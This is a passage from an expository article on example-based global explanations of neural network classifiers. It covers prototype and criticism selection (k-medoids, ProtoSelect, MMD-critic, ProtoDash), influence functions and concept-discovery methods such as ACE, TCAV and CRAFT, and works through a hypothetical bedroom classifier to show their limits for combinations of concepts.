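# Example-based global explanations of neural networks and their limits for combinations of concepts

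## What an example-based explanation is and what people ask of it

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model by showing whole items from a dataset, or parts of them. To explain how a neural network recognises bedrooms, for example, it shows photographs of bedrooms or pieces cut out of photographs, where another method would give a rule or a list of weights. An explanation is global if it describes how the network behaves across a whole class or dataset rather than on one photograph. This work is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make trained models understandable to people.

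Neural networks need explaining because nobody writes their rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts their internal numbers until the outputs fit the training data. AlexNet, an image classifier, has 62 million of these numbers, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020), so a person can't understand the network by reading them one by one.

### Activations, latent space and concepts

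A hypothetical bedroom classifier can illustrate the terms. It is a network that takes a photograph of a room and returns a score between 0 and 1, and it classifies the photograph as a bedroom if the score is at least 0.5. The photographs may contain a bed, a wall and a window, in any combination. All numbers given for this classifier are made up.

Such a network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each output it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that photograph. Suppose the last layer before the score has 64 units. Each photograph then produces an ordered list of 64 activations there. This list is a vector, or a point in a 64-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. Two photographs that are close together in this space will usually get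 similar scores, because the final step computes the score from these 64 numbers alone. Distance in latent space therefore serves as the network's measure of similarity, and photographs whose pixels differ considerably can still be close together.

*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) describes real networks of this shape. They are scene classifiers with ten classes, including bedroom, and each was fine-tuned on 6,187 images. The researchers recorded the outputs of a 64-neuron layer for 1,370 images, giving a table with one row per image and one column per neuron.

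A concept is a property or object that a person can name or recognise, such as "bed" or "striped". The bedroom classifier has no output for "bed", and its training labels distinguish only bedrooms from other rooms, so the concept words come from people. For real scene classifiers, they often come from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which a single expert annotator outlined and named objects and their parts. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports an average of 29 segments per image. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) trained a classifier on ten ADE20K scene categories without these object labels, and used the labels only afterwards to propose names for whatever the hidden units responded to. A given network may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to "bed",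 and whether it does has to be investigated.

### Local and global, after training and by design

A local explanation concerns one input. For example, the owner of a photograph might ask why the classifier called it a bedroom and learn that the reason was the bed in the corner. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) associate local and global explanations with different people. The owner wants a reason for one decision, whereas an auditor looking for systematic bias wants a summary of the whole class and the share of the data it covers. Their method explains real scene classifiers through named objects, so it is the closest real counterpart to the invented bedroom case.

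The border between local and global explanations is gradual. Zhang and colleagues place semi-local explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, between the two. According to La Rosa's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), local methods are more precise about a single prediction but carry no guarantee for the next one, while global methods give an overview but are less precise about individual cases. A global explanation also does not replace the network. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) warns that the same explanation may hold for several classes, so it could not be used to classify inputs.

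Explanation methods also differ in whether the explanation is added after training or built into the network. Post-hoc methods are attempts to describe a trained network from outside or from its activations, without changing its weights. Other methods build the network so that some of its working parts also serve as the explanation. This difference affects fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks. The fidelity of a post-hoc explanation has to be checked each time. In a network that is explainable by design, the examples take part in computing the score, which is meant to secure at least some fidelity in advance.

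### Four formats

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, offer the most useful map of the area. Their survey covers "natural" examples only, that is, real data or crops of real data, and leaves out images that a generator produces. It sorts the methods by the relation between the example and the model:

- similar examples, the training items closest to the input in question;
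- contrastive examples, such as the nearest item that gets a different output (a counterfactual) or a distant one that gets the same output (a semi-factual);
- influential instances, the training items whose removal would change the model most;
- prototypes, which represent a class or a dataset;
- concepts, which a method conveys by showing samples or patches that share them.

Similar and contrastive examples depend on a particular input, so they are local. Influential instances can be global, but they show how training shaped the network more than what the trained network responds to. That leaves prototypes and concepts, which together with the study of single units yield four formats of global explanation.

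The simplest format shows whole examples. A method picks a few training photographs, called prototypes, to stand for the class. Some methods add criticisms, which are photographs that the prototypes represent badly. For the bedroom classifier, the prototypes might be half a dozen double bedrooms taken from the doorway, and a criticism might be a ship's cabin with a bunk. Prototypes picked by comparing the photographs themselves summarise the data. Poché and colleagues point out that the method has to use the network's outputs or its latent space if we want to learn something about the network.

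Another format shows patches, which are regions cut from images. The method groups patches that are close together in latent space and displays each group, and the viewer works out what the patches in it have in common. The survey reproduces an example from CRAFT, a method for discovering concepts without labels, in which separate groups of patches might stand for "chainsaw", "saw's motor" and "jeans". For the bedroom classifier, one group might contain only headboards and pillows.

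Top-activating examples explain a single unit, or a feature that researchers have extracted from many units. A researcher runs a dataset through the network and keeps the inputs on which that unit's activation is highest. If a unit's top nine photographs all show windows with curtains, the researcher would naturally guess that the unit responds to windows. La Rosa classifies such explanations under "learned features" because they address what a component has learned in training.

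In the remaining format, the prototypes are part of the network. ProtoPNet, a 2019 design that the survey describes, learns prototypes as vectors in latent space during training and ties each one to a patch from a training image so that a person can look at it. To classify a new image, the network compares the image's patches with every prototype and multiplies the similarities by learned weights that connect prototypes to classes. In this literature, "prototype" can therefore mean either a photograph that an algorithm selected to describe a network or a vector that the network itself uses.

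### Why examples appeal

People reason from cases. In an example from Poché and colleagues, someone who picks up an unfamiliar video game adapts what worked in similar games. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, made this a procedure: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise it where it does not fit, and retain what was learned. It gained a following in medicine, where a system has to justify its results. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM. One of them, who worked on tools for natural-resource analysts, said that these analysts already relied heavily on analogy and that similar examples gave them clues, for instance about the year in which something had formed.

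Real data, such as photographs from the training set, also have the advantage of being plausible, whereas an image generator can produce a room that no camera could have photographed. The generator is also a second model, which would itself need explaining.

It is less clear how much weight this appeal deserves. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other formats, but they also conclude that the field lacks user studies. Zhang and colleagues rank the types of explanation by explanatory power, with logical rules at the top and examples at the bottom, below scores for input features and accounts of hidden units. This ranking is compatible with the user studies because it is based on how explicit an explanation is, and an explanation can be persuasive without being explicit. A rule states the reason, while an example leaves the viewer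 to construct one.

### What people ask

Interviews by Liao and colleagues produced 170 questions that users ask, or might ask, about AI products. XAI methods for explaining how a system works overall mostly try to convey its full logic, but many of the questions were narrower, such as which features mattered most or whether the system used a certain feature at all. Only three questions related to altered inputs, though the practitioners saw a use for such questions. One practitioner, who worked on a sales tool, complained that an explanation gave an item's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, without indicating whether a skinny cut would have made any difference. All of this evidence is second-hand, from designers at one company, so it shows the variety of users' questions better than their frequency.

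*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) includes questions closer to the bedroom case. It presents a system that answers plain-language queries about stored explanations of an image classifier, such as which features are necessary for the bedroom class and what percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall. The system has 24 query templates, including ones for two objects together, one or the other, one without the other, and the absence of an object. The researchers wrote the templates and generated the training questions from them, so these are questions a person could sensibly ask, but it is unknown how many people do.

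Put to the bedroom classifier, the main types look as follows. A combination question is one about how several concepts jointly affect the output.

| Type of question | For the bedroom classifier | Combination question? |
|---|---|---|
| What is typical? | Which photographs best represent those it counts as bedrooms? | No |
| Which concepts matter? | Does the score change when the bed disappears? The wall? The window? | No, each concept on its own |
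| Are both needed? | Does the photograph stop counting as a bedroom if either the bed or the window disappears? | Yes |
| Is either enough? | Does a bed suffice without a window, and a window without a bed? | Yes |
| Does absence matter? | Does a photograph with a bed score higher if it has no window? | Yes, when the absence goes with another concept |
| Does arrangement matter? | Does the score change if the bed stands away from the wall? | Yes |

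All of these questions are about the classifier, not about bedrooms. Nearly every photograph of a bedroom has a wall in it, but the classifier's score may or may not depend on the wall.

Whether both concepts are needed and whether either is enough are different questions, and the answer to both may be no. If the bed alone accounts for the score, the window is neither needed nor enough. Both concepts may also be needed and still not be enough, because the classifier requires a wall as well.

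The words AND, OR and NOT, as used in logic, make such answers exact. "Bed AND window" is true of a photograph that contains both. "Bed OR window" is true of a photograph that contains one or both, though the everyday "or" often excludes the case where both are there. "NOT window" is true of a photograph without a window. Researchers use all three to describe real units. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports a unit whose best description was (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit, which covers flowers anywhere but in a dining room, and also ball pits. A formula about which objects are present can't express how they are arranged unless an arrangement such as "bed against wall" becomes a concept in its own right.

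AND, OR and NOT suit yes-or-no outputs. The bedroom classifier also returns a score, so a joint effect can be a matter of degree. Suppose that adding a bed to an empty room raises the score by 0.3, adding a window raises it by 0.1, and adding both raises it by 0.6. The separate effects add up to 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is the interaction. The interaction would be negative if the window added less to the score once the bed was there, as one would expect where either object is enough. The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale of the output, so anyone reporting an interaction has to state the scale.

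## Selecting whole training examples to represent a class

The easiest way to show what a class looks like would be to draw photographs at random. But as *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out, random sampling doesn't guarantee that a given item will be close to any of the items drawn. If 2% of the photographs in a large bedroom collection show ship's cabins, ten random photographs will contain no cabin about 82% of the time. Selection algorithms look for a small set that stands for the rest. For the bedroom classifier, the procedure is as follows:

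1. Choose a space in which to measure how similar two photographs are, such as their pixels or the activations of a layer.
2. Choose a rule that scores a candidate set of prototypes.
3. Choose how many prototypes to show.
4. Add a few criticisms.
5. Run the classifier on every selected photograph and print its score beside the picture.

The last step takes little effort and is easy to forget. Poché and colleagues suggest using it to find a model's weaknesses. If a cabin appears as a criticism with a score of 0.2, the viewer learns that the classifier rejects at least one unusual bedroom and can look for others.

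### What the choice of space determines

An algorithm that compares only pixels will select the same prototypes for two classifiers, even if they disagree about every photograph in the collection. One way to make the selection depend on the classifier is to measure the distance between the photographs' activations in its last hidden layer, an approach Poché and colleagues trace to Caruana and colleagues. In DEEL-AI's *MMDCritic*, the user names a layer, and the program converts the photographs to that layer's activations before selecting any examples.

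The model's outputs can also determine which examples are in the candidate pool. If the pool contains only photographs that people labelled as bedrooms, the explanation can't show the kitchens that the classifier wrongly labels as bedrooms. Describing the classifier's own bedroom class requires a pool of photographs that it scores at least 0.5 for that class.

Latent distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity. The bedroom classifier's final step multiplies each of the 64 activations by a weight. If a weight is close to zero, two photographs can differ greatly in that activation with almost no effect on the score. Multiplying the activations by their weights before measuring distance would help. But if distance depended only on the score, a double bedroom and a cabin that both score 0.9 would be identical, and the prototypes would no longer show what the classifier accepts. Poché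 and colleagues conclude that the literature has not established which space is best.

### k-medoids and set cover

To see how the selection rules differ, suppose that six photographs lie at 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 along a single latent dimension. Those at 0, 1 and 2 show double bedrooms, those at 4 and 5 show children's rooms, and the one at 9 shows a ship's cabin.

k-medoids is a clustering method that returns actual items, called medoids. It minimises the sum of the distances from every item to its nearest medoid. If we ask for two medoids, the best pair is 1 and 5, with a total distance of 7. Position 4 would represent the children's rooms just as well, but 5 is one step closer to the cabin, and k-medoids counts the cabin's distance in full.

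The related k-means method returns averages, which need not correspond to any real photograph. KMEx, the method in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), runs k-means on each class in a trained network's latent space and displays the training images nearest to the averages. It then replaces the network's final classifier with a rule that assigns each image to the class of the nearest average. Its accuracy matched the original network's, which suggests that the averages preserve much of what separates the classes. Matching accuracy doesn't show that the original network decides this way, and Gautam and colleagues describe the modified network as another model.

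Neither method considers the other classes when it picks prototypes for one class. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, treat the problem as set cover, which means covering a set of points with as few balls as possible. Their method, ProtoSelect, draws a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate. It minimises the number of points left uncovered, plus the number of times a ball covers a point of another class, plus a small penalty λ for each prototype. An exact solution takes too much computation for large datasets, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the prototype that most improves the total and stops when none does.

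With ε = 1.5, the ball around position 1 covers all three double bedrooms, for a gain of 3 − λ. A ball around 4 or 5 covers both children's rooms, for a gain of 2 − λ. The ball around the cabin covers only the cabin, for a gain of 1 − λ, so the cabin becomes a prototype if λ is below 1. If there were also a kitchen at 9.5, the cabin's ball would cover a point of the wrong class, the gain would drop to −λ, and the cabin would get no prototype.

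Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. It kept only 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people write zeros in more varied ways. With k-medoids, the user would have had to set these proportions. However, the version with the lowest test error, 2.49%, kept 3,372 prototypes, and each of the last 2,914 covered no new image except itself. A set that classifies well can therefore be too large for anyone to look through.

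### MMD-critic, worked by hand

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data, then selects criticisms, which are examples from the regions where the two distributions differ most.

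It measures similarity with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that takes two points and returns a number. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−γ(x − y)²) for points on a line. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, faster if γ is larger. For n data points x and m prototypes z, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

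The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The middle term lowers MMD² when the prototypes are close to many data points, and the last term raises it when the prototypes are close to each other. The greedy algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the data point that gives the lowest MMD².

With γ = 1, the similarity of two photographs is 0.368 at distance 1, 0.018 at distance 2 and practically zero beyond that. For the six photographs, the first term of the formula is 0.230. The similarities of the photograph at position 1 to all six, including itself, add up to 1 + 0.368 + 0.368 = 1.736. Choosing it as the only prototype gives MMD² = 0.230 − 2 × 1.736/6 + 1 = 0.651, the lowest value for any single prototype.

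| Position | Summed similarity to all six | MMD² as the only prototype | MMD² together with 1 | Witness value, given 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.768 | 0.394 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 1.736 | **0.651** | – | – |
| 2 | 1.405 | 0.762 | 0.391 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.768 | **0.210** | – |
| 5 | 1.368 | 0.774 | 0.213 | 0.044 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.274 | **0.167** |

Position 2 has the second-highest summed similarity, but it is too similar to position 1 to be a good second prototype. Adding position 4 instead reduces MMD² to 0.210, slightly lower than adding position 5 would, so position 4 is chosen. Moving towards the cabin helps in k-medoids but not in MMD-critic, because the kernel is practically zero at distances of both 4 and 5.

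To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ),

which compares how densely the data and the prototypes surround a point x. A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the data there, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. The algorithm looks for points outside the prototype set where the absolute value of f is large. It also adds a term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix, that favours criticisms unlike each other. For a single criticism this term is log 1 = 0, so the witness value alone decides. The cabin has no prototype nearby and gets 1/6 − 0 = 0.167, while the other candidates stay below 0.05. The explanation therefore consists of a double bedroom and a children's room as prototypes and the cabin as a criticism.

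Whether the cabin is a prototype or a criticism depends on how many prototypes we ask for. If we ask for three, the greedy algorithm adds the cabin as a prototype because this lowers MMD² to 0.105, compared with 0.144 for the next best candidate. Being a criticism is therefore not a fixed property of a photograph, and a viewer needs to know how many prototypes the algorithm was allowed.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value of the objective if every addition improves the objective, and improves it less the larger the set already is (a property called submodularity). Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides that share the paper's title, lists conditions sufficient for both properties. One is that, when each point's similarity to itself is 1, no two different points among the n points have a similarity above 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). For six points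 the limit is about 0.004, while neighbours in the example have a similarity of 0.368, although the greedy pair is still the best pair there. For a class of 1,000 photographs the limit is about one in a billion, and a kernel that narrow would treat nearly all of them as unrelated. In practice, then, we can probably infer little from the guarantee about the prototypes a user sees.

### Prototypes with weights

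*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) removes the strict condition on the kernel and gives each prototype a non-negative weight. Its guarantee is weaker, but it covers any symmetric positive definite kernel. At each step, ProtoDash computes how steeply the objective would rise if each remaining point were given some weight, adds the point with the steepest rise, and recomputes all the weights.

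On the six photographs, ProtoDash picks 1, then 4, then 9, with weights of about 0.29, 0.23 and 0.17. From the weights, a viewer can see that the cabin stands for less of the data than the double bedroom does, which would not be visible from the three pictures alone. The steepness is also the witness function with these weights in place of 1/m, so the next prototype ProtoDash adds is the point that the current ones under-represent most. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the least-weighted or most distant examples as criticisms.

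ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. An auditor could use this to choose training photographs that represent the ones a network misclassifies, and so see which part of the training set the misclassified photographs resemble. *SPOT* also gives its prototypes weights, but it measures discrepancy by the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto another.

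### Influential examples are not typical ones

None of these rules considers how the network came to behave as it does. Influence functions address this by estimating how the trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The direct method would be to remove the example and train again, which is too expensive to repeat for every photograph. In the formula that Poché and colleagues take from Koh and Liang, the influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example t is

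−∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on an example, and its gradient ∇ℓ lists its slope with respect to each parameter. The matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The formula uses H to account for how much the other training examples limit the change. Influence on one test example is local, but adding it up over many test examples gives a global list of the photographs that shaped the classifier most.

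Such a list serves a different purpose from a set of prototypes. If the training set contains 400 similar double bedrooms, removing one changes almost nothing, because the other 399 still move the parameters in the same direction. A kitchen mislabelled as a bedroom has no similar examples with the same label to make it redundant. It also has a high loss, and so a large gradient, which raises its influence further. The list may therefore be full of outliers and labelling errors, which makes it useful for cleaning the data but misleading as a picture of the class. The influence estimates may also be unreliable. The formula assumes a well-behaved loss and training that has reached its optimum, and Poché and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues that found the estimates fragile for deep networks, where these assumptions fail.

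### Selecting examples for language models

Most work from 2026 on large models continues this influence-based approach and explains single outputs rather than classes. Memory use is one obstacle. *Select or Project?* (2026) estimates that a single gradient of a billion-parameter model takes over 4 GB, and proposes computing with a well-chosen subset of the gradient's components.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, examined how to pick a few texts from an influence ranking. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and scored each selection by how well a weighted average of its gradients reproduced the gradient of the output being explained. A score of 0 decibels is no better than using no examples, and a negative score is worse. When they selected ten texts, the most influential scored about −22 decibels, random ones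 scored −2.6, and only the least influential did better than random, at −0.1.

This seems to be strong evidence against influence rankings, though part of the gap may come from the score. The weights must add up to 1, so texts with large gradients can't be scaled down, whereas texts with tiny gradients produce a reconstruction near zero, which scores about 0 decibels by definition. The comparison with a simple search for overlapping words is harder to explain this way. The ten texts with the most overlap scored 22 decibels, and a version that also required the chosen texts to cover the other candidates reached 30. Schoenegger and Roth's coverage rule is closely related to k-medoids, so the older idea of representativeness is useful even for explaining one output.

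The nearest counterpart for classes is ProtoSurE, a separate prototype model from *Learning to Explain* (2025) that is trained to reproduce a language model's classifications. The training also favours prototypes that each match some training sentence and don't overlap. Even close agreement between the two models would not show that the language model itself compares sentences with prototypes. For image networks, *TraNCE* (2025) still uses MMD-critic to select image regions.

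### Known faults

The examples that all of these methods select depend on the chosen space and on settings within it that few viewers would think to ask about. If γ in the six-photograph example is 0.05 instead of 1, MMD-critic picks positions 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 4, even though the photographs and the network are the same. Accuracy can guide such choices when prototypes are used to classify, but there is no comparable test when they only serve as an explanation.

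Any of these selection rules can leave a rare subgroup without a prototype. MMD-critic favours dense regions, and ProtoSelect leaves points uncovered if they have too many neighbours from other classes. In Bien and Tibshirani's experiment on proteins, whole branches of related proteins had no prototype for this reason. Criticisms help only if the subgroup is separate from the rest of the class in the chosen space. Suppose the bedroom classifier wrongly places living rooms with large windows among the double bedrooms in its latent space. The prototypes then represent these living rooms well in that space, so the witness function is small there and none of them is selected as a criticism, although an auditor would especially want to see them. Requiring diverse prototypes doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gautam and colleagues found that prototypes from methods designed for diversity did not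 necessarily capture more of the attributes present in the images.

Even a well-chosen set leaves the viewer to work out what its members have in common. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. Whole photographs make this harder because they have so many features in common. Six prototypes of the bedroom class may all contain a bed, a wall, a lamp and a window, and the network may have grouped them by any of these, by several together, or by a soft light that the viewer doesn't notice. Contrasting examples can rule out some of these explanations, but the printed scores can't because all six photographs score high.

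## Finding image patches that stand for concepts

Viewers can identify a concept more easily from patches than from whole photographs, because six patches that all show headboards have little in common besides the headboard. Patch-based methods usually also score each group of patches by how much its concept matters to the classifier.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) presented TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how sensitive a trained network is to a concept. The user collects example images of the concept. People can only test the concepts they think of, so Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) automated the collection of examples in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*.

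### ACE, from photographs to groups of patches

Their method, ACE, takes a trained classifier and some images of one class. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, with these steps:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and divide each into segments, which are small regions of similar pixels. Do this three times per image, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts of objects and textures.
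2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and fill the empty area with grey.
3. Run the segments through the network and record their activations at one layer.
4. Group the activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means.
5. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
6. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score and show the clusters with the highest scores.

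The first step produces about 7,250 segments, and at most 1,000 remain after the fifth. Ghorbani and colleagues discard so many to keep the groups coherent. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a cluster, while the grass in a single photograph is irrelevant to the class and gets dropped. But the same filtering also removes rare concepts. If the sample contained a single ship's cabin, ACE would drop a cluster of its portholes even if the classifier relied on them heavily.

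People find the surviving groups coherent. In a test, 30 participants found the odd one out among six images 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labelled groups. Naming the groups was harder. On average, 56% of participants described a group with the word most often used for it, or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If viewers don't know which of these is right, they can't tell whether the network would respond to a person seen from behind.

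### The concept activation vector and the TCAV score

To score a cluster, ACE uses its segments as the concept's examples. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of random images. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the concept. For an image x, let f(x) be the activations at the chosen layer and h the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the slope of h in the direction v:

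S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "window" would raise the bedroom score for 80 of 100 bedroom photographs, the TCAV score for windows is 0.8, however large or small the increases are.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

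Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important if its presence is necessary for the correct prediction, but a TCAV score measures something weaker. Windows could have a score of 1 because a little more "window" always raises the classifier's output for the class, even if the classifier would still assign every photograph to that class with the windows removed.

They did run tests that come closer to their definition. On 1,000 validation images, the five highest-scoring concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had got right. The researchers added and removed concepts in order of their scores, so we can't tell from these tests which of the five the network doesn't need. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image.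 For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so for those classes it evidently doesn't need the parts in their usual arrangement. Every collage had all four concepts, so it's unclear whether the network needs all of them.

ACE is good at finding concepts that people might not think to test. For the basketball class, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

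### CRAFT, directions and amounts

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows a bed under a window has to count as either a bed or a window. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which describes each activation vector as a sum of concepts in different amounts. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of factorisation in a framework called ICE, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) did best on both fidelity and interpretability.

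Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. Their own method, CRAFT, starts from the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their labels, so that its mistakes are included. It takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them to the input size, which avoids ACE's grey filling. For a convolutional network, it then averages the activations over all positions in the crop. With n crops and p activations per crop, this gives a matrix A with n rows and p columns. NMF looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

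(U, W) = arg min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Each of the r columns of W is a concept direction, and each row of U holds the amounts of the r concepts in one crop. No entry can be negative, so concepts can add up but never cancel each other. For each concept, the viewer sees the crops with the largest amounts of it.

A made-up example with three crops, three activations and two concepts has an exact solution. The directions are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which a viewer would probably name "bed" and "window" after looking at the crops.

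| Crop | Activations | Amount of "bed" | Amount of "window" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headboard and pillows | (6, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Window with curtains | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Bed under a window | (3, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The last row is 1 × (3, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) = (3, 2, 2). k-means with two clusters would assign this crop to the window cluster, which is slightly closer, and the explanation would omit the bed in the crop.

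This calculation doesn't use the class score. Given the same crops, NMF therefore finds the same directions and amounts for two classifiers with identical activations at this layer, even if one requires both a bed and a window and the other accepts either.

CRAFT uses the network's score only to compute each concept's importance. It multiplies the concept amounts by random factors between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network. It then estimates what share of the variation in the score involves each concept, alone or jointly with others (the concept's total Sobol index). To check the ranking, Fel and colleagues deleted or inserted concepts in order of importance. The network's output changed faster than when they ranked the concepts by TCAV score.

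CRAFT also has a recursive step for concepts that a viewer can't make sense of. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of such a concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, where the concept may separate into several sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts, who had to find the odd one out among five crops. The non-experts improved from 61% correct answers with the original concepts to 67% with the sub-concepts. The experts went from 70% to 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

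CRAFT's final component traces a concept back to the pixels of a particular image. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter apparently from photographs of people clearing snow. This explains the mistake much better than a heat map that only highlights a region. But it doesn't show whether "dirt" alone would have been enough to cause the mistake, or whether the network needed both concepts together.

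### How much of the accuracy the concepts recover

A list of important concepts may still omit something the network depends on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They compute how similar the activations of each part of an image are to each concept vector and set small values to zero. A small added network, g, then learns to turn these concept scores back into activations, which go through the unchanged rest of the original network. The completeness score is

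η = (best accuracy from the concept scores − a) / (accuracy of the original network − a),

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. If the bedroom classifier is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the concept scores lead to 86%, then η = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

Completeness can detect a joint effect that TCAV misses. Suppose that beds and windows each appear in half of the photographs, independently, and that the classifier accepts a photograph if it has exactly one of the two (the XOR rule). Knowing about only one of them doesn't let us do better than guessing, so η = 0 for "bed" alone and for "window" alone. For both together, η = 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that a TCAV score might miss such concepts because it depends only on slopes. Half of the accepted photographs have only a bed, and adding a window would lower their scores, so the TCAV score for windows could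 easily be near 0.5, the value that counts as no effect.

Yeh and colleagues propose finding concepts by searching for vectors with high completeness, while also rewarding patches that resemble each other. They tried the method on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. Participants identified all five shapes from the patches it selected, compared with three from ACE's patches. On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97.

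Even a perfect completeness score does not show which rule the classifier uses to combine the concepts. "Bed" and "window" are complete for a classifier that requires both, for one that accepts either and for the XOR classifier, because in each case the answer depends only on which objects are present. The concepts are combined inside g and the rest of the network, which the explanation does not show. Yeh and colleagues also divide the completeness score among the concepts, using a formula from game theory (the Shapley value), and call the result ConceptSHAP. Here the two concepts play symmetrical roles under all three rules, so each gets half of the total whichever rule the classifier uses.

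Another, smaller problem is that the score compares accuracies, and two classifiers can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different photographs. A high η is therefore weaker evidence than image-by-image agreement with the network.

### Choices that change the concepts

**Patch size.** Suppose the crops in the NMF example were wide enough that each contained some bed and some window, with activations (3, 2, 2), (6, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 3). The directions (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) still fit exactly, with amounts (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). But the directions (6, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 3) also fit exactly, with amounts (⅓, ⅓), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their concepts are "bed with some window" and "window with some bed". The data therefore give no reason to prefer the separate objects to the mixtures. Very small patches avoid this problem but may show only textures. Fel and colleagues acknowledge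 that NMF solutions need not be unique. They report little variation between runs, which suggests that the algorithm is stable but can't show that it has found the network's own concepts.

**Number of concepts.** If there are too few concepts, different things end up in one group, and if there are too many, one thing is split across several. ACE found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network distinguishes them. This matters for questions about combinations, because a viewer might conclude that any of three concepts is enough when there is only one. Sometimes the number is chosen to suit the reader more than the network. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) starts from a method that produces a separate heat map for each neuron, about 8,000 per image for the network it discusses.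 It uses NMF to reduce the most relevant of these to ten, citing the limited number of items that people can take in.

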